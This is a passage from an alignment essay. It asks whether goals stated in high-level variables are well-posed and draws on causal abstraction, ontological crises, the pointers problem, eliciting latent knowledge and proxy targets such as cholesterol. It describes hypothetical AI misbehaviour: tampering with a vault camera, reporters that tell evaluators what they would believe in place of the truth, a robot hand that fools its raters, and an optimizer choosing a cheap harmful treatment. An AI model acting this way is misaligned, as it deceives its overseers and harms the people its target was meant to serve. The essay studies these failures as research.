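We might instead accept any map, however complicated, if it also works on inputs that weren't used to find it. The non-linear maps for Pythia worked on new sentences, but the names in those sentences had appeared in training. When Sutter and colleagues tested the largest model on names that were new as well, the map for the random model failed. The map for the trained model was still perfect, and even a linear map did fairly well. This is their most encouraging result, because it distinguishes a model that has learned something from one that hasn't, without assuming that variables are linear.

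Geiger and colleagues also rely on generalisation, though they don't use it to define what a network implements. They say that a network implements an algorithm, in a minimal sense, whenever there is a suitable map of any kind, because the map lets us control the network's answers. This includes the circuit in which D₁ is idle. But an explanation should also predict new cases. If a child has learned to compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces by checking each pair first, we would expect the child to cope when we replace the faces with arrows. An explanation in terms of D₁ and D₂ gives us no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a language model would handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

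To locate a variable, someone has to choose which inputs it should cover. The random Pythia model passes when we test it on new sentences but fails on new names. Nothing inside the network makes the second test the right one. We prefer it because we are interested in a skill that works for any name. Geiger and colleagues accept this and expect the right restrictions on maps to vary with the system, the task and what we want to explain.

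*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) measures the range of inputs over which a proposed variable holds. It tries the swap between every pair of inputs in a sample, then groups inputs that can stand in for one another. This is more useful than one average score because it shows where the variable holds and where it fails. The method still needs a tolerance, which the paper sets at 98% of swaps within a group succeeding.

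### Several explanations for one behaviour

More than one explanation can pass even strict tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues examined networks so small that they could list every candidate algorithm and circuit (a set of connected components that together produce a behaviour). Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. Several algorithms had an interchange accuracy of 100%, and so did several locations for the same algorithm. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that the number of valid explanations in the 2025 study grew dramatically with network size.

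Some of these kinds of non-uniqueness matter more than others. If a network keeps the same variable in two places, both places sort the inputs into the same groups, so there is still only one variable even though it has no unique location. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports something similar in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Searches that used different inputs for the same task found circuits with different parts, but the circuits were interchangeable. Non-uniqueness is more serious when two algorithms with different intermediate variables fit the network equally well, because then we can't say which variables the network has.

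Circuits aren't always interchangeable, however. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the analysis in defensible ways, and the resulting circuits did not do the same job. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took groups of neurons that seemed to explain the answers of three families of language models and tested every subset of each group. Alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high. Uniqueness may therefore be a matter of degree and vary between inputs to the same model.

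The same work compared two standard ways of disabling a neuron, setting its activation to zero and replacing it with the activation from another input. The two methods gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. The result therefore depends on which intervention the experimenter makes, much as scores for causal emergence depended on how often the experimenter makes each intervention.

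None of these methods finds a variable without some choice by the analyst. Most first need someone to propose an algorithm to look for. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) removes that step by proving that a procedure for learning causal models from data will recover a causal abstraction of a system, without a proposed candidate, if the system has a low-rank structure. Roughly, this means that many neurons do similar jobs, so a few underlying factors account for their effects. Whether a network has this structure is a fact about the network, so this result comes closer than the others to finding a privileged variable. But the abstraction only has to reproduce the effects of the interventions "of interest", and the network doesn't determine which those are.

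## Is an alignment target defined over high-level variables well-posed?

Suppose someone tells an AI system to improve human health. The system predicts the world with its own variables, which may not include "health." Researchers who look for it inside the network have to choose which maps from the network's internal states to "health" to allow and which inputs to test, and different choices can lead to different variables. So it isn't obvious that the instruction determines a goal.

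The mathematician Jacques Hadamard called a problem well-posed if a solution exists, there is only one, and small changes in the data change the solution only slightly. We can adapt these conditions to an alignment target by applying them to the referent of its variable, meaning whatever the variable corresponds to in the system's model of the world.

- Existence: the variable has a referent.
- Uniqueness: if several candidate referents fit all the cases people have already judged, they also rank new actions in the same order.
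- Stability: the referent is still the right one after the system has learned more about the world and has begun to optimize for the target.

An alignment target can be unique in this sense without having a single referent. For example, a system that tries to keep a patient's temperature normal will act the same way whether it works in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

### A corridor with an extra cell

The existence condition can fail when a system learns something. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces its classical model with a quantum one, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects and may not appear in the new model at all. De Blanc calls an agent's model of the world its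 ontology, and this situation an ontological crisis.

An agent whose goal concerned only its own inputs, such as a reward signal, would never have such a crisis, because its inputs stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and an agent that cares only about a signal may manipulate the signal.

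De Blanc instead proposes a map φ from the states of the new model to the states of the old one. If U is the old utility function, the agent values a new state s at U(φ(s)). The map can be probabilistic, in which case the agent averages U over the old states that s might correspond to.

1. Describe each model by its transition matrices, one for each action, and by a matrix of what the agent would see in each state.
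2. Pick a map φ from new states to old ones, and a second map that goes back.
3. Translate a new state into the old model, let the old model predict the result of an action, and translate the prediction back. Compare it with the new model's own prediction. Do the same in the other direction, and compare what the agent would see.
4. Adjust both maps until the total mismatch is as small as possible.

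This resembles the test for closure, except that it compares two models of the world and lets the fit be imperfect.

De Blanc tried it on an agent in a corridor of four cells. The agent can move left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best map from ten runs matched each new end with the same end of the old corridor and split the new center cell about equally between the two old middle cells. The agent therefore gives the new right end a utility of 1 and every other cell 0, which is what most people would want.

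The method does less well with a slightly different goal. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four cells. That cell was both third from the left and second from the right, but in the longer corridor these are two different cells. De Blanc's map gives a utility of 1 to the cell second from the right and about 0.5 to the one third from the left, so the agent will go to the cell second from the right, although the original goal provided no reason to prefer it.

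Some goals can't be translated at all. De Blanc requires the map to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how anyone labels their states. In the eight-state chain, states 1 to 7 behave identically. If an agent wanted to be in state 3 but couldn't see any difference among these seven states, the method couldn't find state 3 in a new model. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large models.

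### The happiness of ghosts

A referent can also be missing from the start. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth points out that people mostly care about things they infer rather than observe, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. In his terms, human values are a function of latent variables in human models of the world. People also care about the actual values of these variables rather than their own estimates. Someone who wants a missing friend to be happy, for example, doesn't just want to believe that the friend is happy.

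Some people want ghosts to be happy. If there are no ghosts, an AI system that wants to help has nothing to make happy, even though "ghost" plays the same role in the person's model as "friend" does. Wentworth describes this as a dilemma, because the system may predict badly if it uses the person's model, but the variables the person cares about may not be defined in a better one.

Asking people doesn't get around the problem. Wentworth imagines a system that shows us pictures of possible worlds and has us rank them. If the pictures of one world leave out a genocide, we will rank that world as highly as one without a genocide. The system may then conclude that we mind mass killings only when they are in the news. It could have us rank its actions instead, but we can't foresee all their effects, and some actions won't fit into our models. A premodern person would have had no variable for genetic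 engineering. Watching our behaviour doesn't help much either, because it doesn't show how much we value the happiness of people our choices never affect.

Wentworth thinks some words do have referents. Looking at one tree gives information about other trees, so an alien with a very different model of the world could still notice the pattern and see what our word "tree" refers to. Health seems more like trees than ghosts in this respect, since knowing that someone is healthy helps predict a lot about their next few years.

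There is also some reason to expect a capable system to contain the information it would need. *General agents contain world models* (2025) argues that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. That model may still have no variable for health, for instance if it only tracks molecules. It is then easier to establish that some function of the molecules represents health than to identify which one does.

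### Two ways to answer a question

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain how training might pick out the wrong one. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor receives video of the vault and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the system learns to choose actions whose videos look good. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera could produce a perfect video.

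The predictor must in some sense have information about the tampering, or it couldn't predict what the camera will show afterwards. Christiano and colleagues want to train another part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They can train it only on cases where people are sure of the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would answer correctly in all of these cases.

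- A direct translator works out the answer from the predictor's own variables. If these record what is at each point in space, it can find the diamond's position and check whether that position is inside the vault.
- A human simulator works out what a person who saw the video and the actions would believe, and gives that answer.

Suppose one new plan stops a thief but leaves the camera badly out of focus, and another lets the thief take the diamond but puts a photograph of it in front of the lens. A system that relies on the direct translator will prefer the first plan, while one that relies on the human simulator will prefer the second. The uniqueness condition therefore fails, because the two candidates agree on every known case but rank these new plans in opposite orders.

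Predictable mistakes in the training labels make the problem worse because they favor a human simulator over a direct translator. If people label 1,000 cases and get 20 wrong in a predictable way, a direct translator matches 980 of the labels, while a human simulator can match all 1,000. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an agent robustly capable if it does as well as possible on the training objective under every change in its circumstances. If the evaluator makes mistakes that an agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent simulates the evaluator.

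Friedl and colleagues' main theorem covers feedback without mistakes. Suppose an engineer correctly labels many pieces of code as working or broken, but would miss certain subtle faults that don't occur in the training set. An agent that reports what it believes about the code and one that predicts the engineer's labels will both get perfect scores. If the training method doesn't favour one equally capable agent over another, it may produce the one that predicts labels. Friedl and colleagues conclude that no method that depends only on an agent's behaviour can guarantee honesty.

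The theorem doesn't establish how likely the bad outcome is, and it doesn't rule out methods that look inside the agent or favour one kind of reporter over another. But it is hard to find a preference that helps. A human simulator ignores much of the predictor's internal state, so we might reward reporters whose answers vary with that state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how this could fail. A reporter could use the predictor's state as a random seed to choose among the situations that a person would consider possible. Its answers would then depend on the state without giving us any information about it. Flexible maps have a similar problem, because they can use a network's activity without reflecting how the network uses it.

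Friedl and colleagues prove all this assuming that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables. They leave open what would count as an honest answer to a question about a variable with no counterpart in the agent's model. So uniqueness can fail even when existence is guaranteed.

### A cheaper way to lower cholesterol

Total cholesterol has a clear referent, since any good model of the body will determine how much cholesterol is in the blood. It can still be a bad target. In an invented example, a health service wants to prevent heart attacks and tells an AI system to lower patients' total cholesterol. Without treatment, a patient's risk of a heart attack is 10%. A drug that lowers LDL reduces the risk to 6%, and a drug that lowers HDL by the same amount raises it to 13%. In the past, 90% of the treatments that lowered total cholesterol worked on LDL and 10% on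 HDL, so the average risk after treatment was

0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 13% = 6.7%.

Lowering total cholesterol looks like a good target from these records, but it can favour a harmful policy. Suppose the LDL drug costs £100 per patient and the HDL drug costs £80. With £1 million, the system can treat 10,000 patients with the LDL drug and prevent 400 heart attacks, or treat 12,500 with the HDL drug and cause 375. The second policy reduces total cholesterol by 25% more than the first.

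The result depends on what share of the patients get the HDL drug.

| Share of patients given the HDL drug | Average risk of a heart attack |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0% |
| 10% (past practice) | 6.7% |
| 30% | 8.1% |
| 57% | 10.0% (same as no treatment) |
| 100% (cheapest policy) | 13.0% |

The patients' bodies work the same way in every row. But lowering total cholesterol is an ambiguous intervention, so its average effect depends on how often doctors use each kind of treatment. An optimizer replaces the intervention distribution of past practice with a new one, and it has an incentive to choose the cheapest kind of treatment, even if doctors rarely used it before.

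*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues more formally for a similar conclusion about cholesterol. If interventions can change LDL and HDL separately, a causal model that contains only total cholesterol and heart disease may be invalid whichever way the arrow between them points.

We can also limit how far the result of optimizing such a target can fall short of what the designers expected. They expected a risk of 6.7%, and the worst version of the treatment gives 13%, so the risk can be at most 6.3 percentage points higher than expected. If both drugs had the same effect on heart attacks, the difference would be zero whichever one the system used. A grouping is therefore safe to optimize if everything in it that the system can bring about is equally good by the standard people care about.

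That standard may cover several outcomes. In a made-up example from Spirtes and Scheines's *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, every way of bringing total cholesterol to a medium level gives the same 30% risk of heart disease, but the risk of a second disease is 20% if HDL is low and 90% if it is high. Checking the target only against heart disease would not reveal this difference.

Total cholesterol was an unstable target in heart disease research. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* reports that some early diet experiments found that higher total cholesterol increased heart disease and others found the opposite, because the diets changed LDL and HDL in different ways. LDL has been a much better target. *Causal discernment and the direction of clinical research* (2026) describes a trial of 4,444 patients with coronary heart disease, in which 622 patients on a placebo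 and 431 on simvastatin, a drug that lowers LDL, had major coronary events.

HDL has been a disappointing treatment target. *HDL Function Versus Small Dense LDL* reviews a trial in which HDL rose from about 35 to 42 mg/dL in patients who took niacin, with no reduction in cardiovascular events. *Achieving More Optimal Lipid Control with Non-Statin Lipid Lowering Therapy* reports that several drugs that block the transfer of cholesterol from HDL to LDL failed or proved toxic. Another drug in this group, anacetrapib, helped a little, but by lowering the other kinds of cholesterol rather than by raising HDL. These trials give no reason to think that lowering HDL would raise anyone's risk to 13%, so that figure is only an illustration. They also show that splitting a bad variable into parts doesn't guarantee that each part is a good target.

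If the health service had asked for fewer heart attacks, or for better health, this would have ruled out the HDL drug but brought back the earlier difficulties. Total cholesterol is easy to locate in a model but unstable under optimization. If "health" means everything that people value about the condition of their bodies, it is stable almost by definition but much harder to locate.

### Naming the observers

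An alignment target can be well-posed even if its variables aren't privileged. If the variables depend on the observer, the target is well-posed once it specifies the observers, and for alignment these are the people whose values count. The target can name them and use "healthy" to mean what they mean by it. An AI system can learn the distinction from them even if it has no other use for it.

People's reasons for wanting to be healthy don't depend on whether the distinction between health and illness is also privileged in physics. Privileged groupings might even be worse for defining an alignment target, because they could merge states that people want to keep apart. For example, the best predictive grouping of the eight-state chain merges states that someone betting on odd numbers wants to distinguish.

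The more serious objection is that people's concepts may not cover new situations. Before hospitals had ventilators, a person whose brain stopped working soon stopped breathing too, so doctors rarely had to decide which of the two determined whether the person was dead. Ventilators could keep such a person breathing, and the way people had used the word "dead" didn't settle whether it applied. A system that pursued health with new technology could produce many such cases. It couldn't resolve them by studying people more closely if there was no fact yet about what people meant.

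*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes the broader claim that human values are too complex and too implicit to formalize as a utility function. They come from many mechanisms that evolved at different times and respond to different contexts. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will write the function down, but one could still exist, since a function can take the context as an input. However, if two of these mechanisms conflict in a context that is new to both, nothing may determine which should take precedence.

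Another difficulty is that the system can influence the people whose judgments define its target. If the target is whatever people will call healthy in ten years, the system could meet it by persuading them to lower their standards. Using what people call healthy today prevents this, but it also preserves today's mistakes. So the target has to specify when, and under what conditions, people's judgments count. People also have preferences about this, which is a reason to let them decide how to extend their concepts instead of fixing a rule in advance.

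Whether a target is well-posed therefore depends on which actions are available. People's present idea of health is clear enough for them to rank two treatments for malaria, but perhaps not two ways of redesigning the human body.

### Pointing to what people mean

Anthropic uses this approach in its published guidance for its model Claude. When the guidance uses an ethical term without defining it, the term is meant to have its normal meaning in that context. If there is a true ethics that binds all rational agents, Anthropic hopes Claude will follow it. If there isn't, Claude should follow a "privileged basin of consensus" that would emerge as humanity's moral traditions grow in ways that people endorse. If that doesn't exist either, Claude should follow the ideals in the document itself, refined by reflection that people committed to those ideals would accept.

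The fallbacks are a sensible response to the existence problem, because the last one gives the target some content even if the first two refer to nothing. They help less with uniqueness, because moral traditions could grow in several ways that people would endorse, and these might result in different moral views. A system could also be wrong about which fallback applies, for instance by concluding that a universal ethics exists when it doesn't.

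A system that learns what people mean from their feedback has to allow for their mistakes. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling what the evaluator believes. They mention a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball but sometimes only moved in front of it. Evaluators who watched the video approved because they thought the hand had succeeded. If we know what they believed, we can count their approval as evidence that they value grasping the ball rather than having a hand in front of it.

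Lang and Forré assume that people evaluate events by adding up features:

actual value = Σ (strength of feature × value of feature)

feedback = Σ (believed strength of feature × value of feature)

In the vault example, let r₁ and r₂ be the values of two features, the diamond being there and the camera working. Suppose the evaluators always believe either that both features are present or that neither is. Their feedback then determines only r₁ + r₂. The same feedback could come from people who care only about the diamond or from people who care only about the camera, and they would disagree about a plan that loses the diamond but leaves the camera intact. If the evaluators even once see the diamond safe in a vault with a broken camera, their feedback also determines r₁ and therefore r₂. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears in general when the evaluators' beliefs, taken together,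 span all the combinations of features that can occur.

This gives a precise condition for uniqueness. The evaluators don't have to be right about what happened, but someone has to know what they believed. Lang and Forré relax this requirement by allowing any model whose features translate linearly into the evaluators' features in a way that fits the evaluators' beliefs. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, but they haven't tested this. Their approach also assumes that the evaluators already have the features that matter, so it wouldn't have settled how to apply the word "dead" to a patient on a ventilator.

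### Variables that other models must contain

If a variable in an alignment target is a natural latent and the premises of Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 theorem hold, an AI system's model must contain something that corresponds to it, at least implicitly. Supporters of this approach hope to find such variables inside a system and direct its planning at them.

The conditions for a natural latent would correctly reject total cholesterol. If the parts of the system are two blood samples from the same patient, either sample reveals the total, so the total is redundant. But it doesn't mediate between the samples, because even given the total, they share information about how much of the cholesterol is LDL. A natural latent would have to include LDL and HDL separately, along with the patient's blood group and everything else the samples have in common, and the theorem doesn't determine which of these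 we should care about.

Optimization can undermine this remedy too. Suppose two cameras watch the vault. Normally, either recording shows whether the diamond is there, so its presence is close to a natural latent over the two recordings. If a system learns to feed both cameras the same false picture, the recordings still agree, but the information they share is now the system's choice of picture. The theorem still holds, but for a different variable. A designer who used natural latents would have to choose parts that the system can't tamper with, or check that the variable stays the same whatever actions the system might take.

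### Keeping several candidates, and optimizing less

A system doesn't have to settle on one referent. In the main version of Spirtes and Scheines's example, bringing total cholesterol to a medium level gives a 10% or an 80% risk of heart disease, depending on the method. Spirtes and Scheines consider several honest ways to describe the effect: give the whole range, put probabilities on the different methods, or reply "can't tell". They regard a single number as misleading, and they point out that a randomized trial would produce one.

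An AI system could treat an unclear target in the same ways. If "lower cholesterol" might mean total cholesterol or LDL, the LDL drug satisfies both readings and the HDL drug satisfies only one. A system that took both readings seriously would have a reason to spend the extra £20 per patient, or at least to ask which was meant. Anthropic's guidance favours calibrated uncertainty across ethical positions over a fixed framework. But uncertainty helps only if the right reading is among the candidates. If we trained ten reporters for the vault and all of them were human simulators, they would agree that a stolen diamond was safe.

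The last option is to require less of the target. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that it would be enough to get a significant portion of the benefits of very capable systems, and that researchers shouldn't hold out for an AI system whose values we would be happy to see optimized arbitrarily hard. By his lower standard, a target could be good enough even if it would fail under extreme optimization.

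The drug example shows roughly how much restraint is necessary. Suppose the system chooses at random from the cheaper half of the prescriptions that doctors already write, instead of looking for the cheapest policy. HDL drugs make up 10% of all prescriptions, so they make up 20% of the cheaper half, and the average risk is 7.4%. If the system chooses from the cheapest tenth, every patient gets the HDL drug and the risk is 13%. Moderate selection keeps most of the benefit here, but someone has to know roughly how much selection is safe. Staying close to past practice also rules out any treatment that doctors have never tried.

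Anthropic combines its broad target with a few hard constraints, such as never assisting in a bioweapons attack. These restrict Claude's own actions rather than giving it outcomes to promote, so Claude isn't supposed to do whatever it takes to prevent such attacks by others. Claude can always satisfy all the constraints at once by refusing to act, and Anthropic accepts that this will sometimes lead to a worse result.

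A constraint of this kind can work with less precisely defined variables than a goal can. "Bioweapon" is also a high-level term with unclear edges, but Anthropic wants the constraints to decide only flagrant cases, where almost any reasonable definition gives the same answer. A system that pursues some other goal can still have a reason to look for actions just outside a constraint. For those actions, Anthropic relies on Claude's judgment, and therefore on the broader target, whose referents are less certain.
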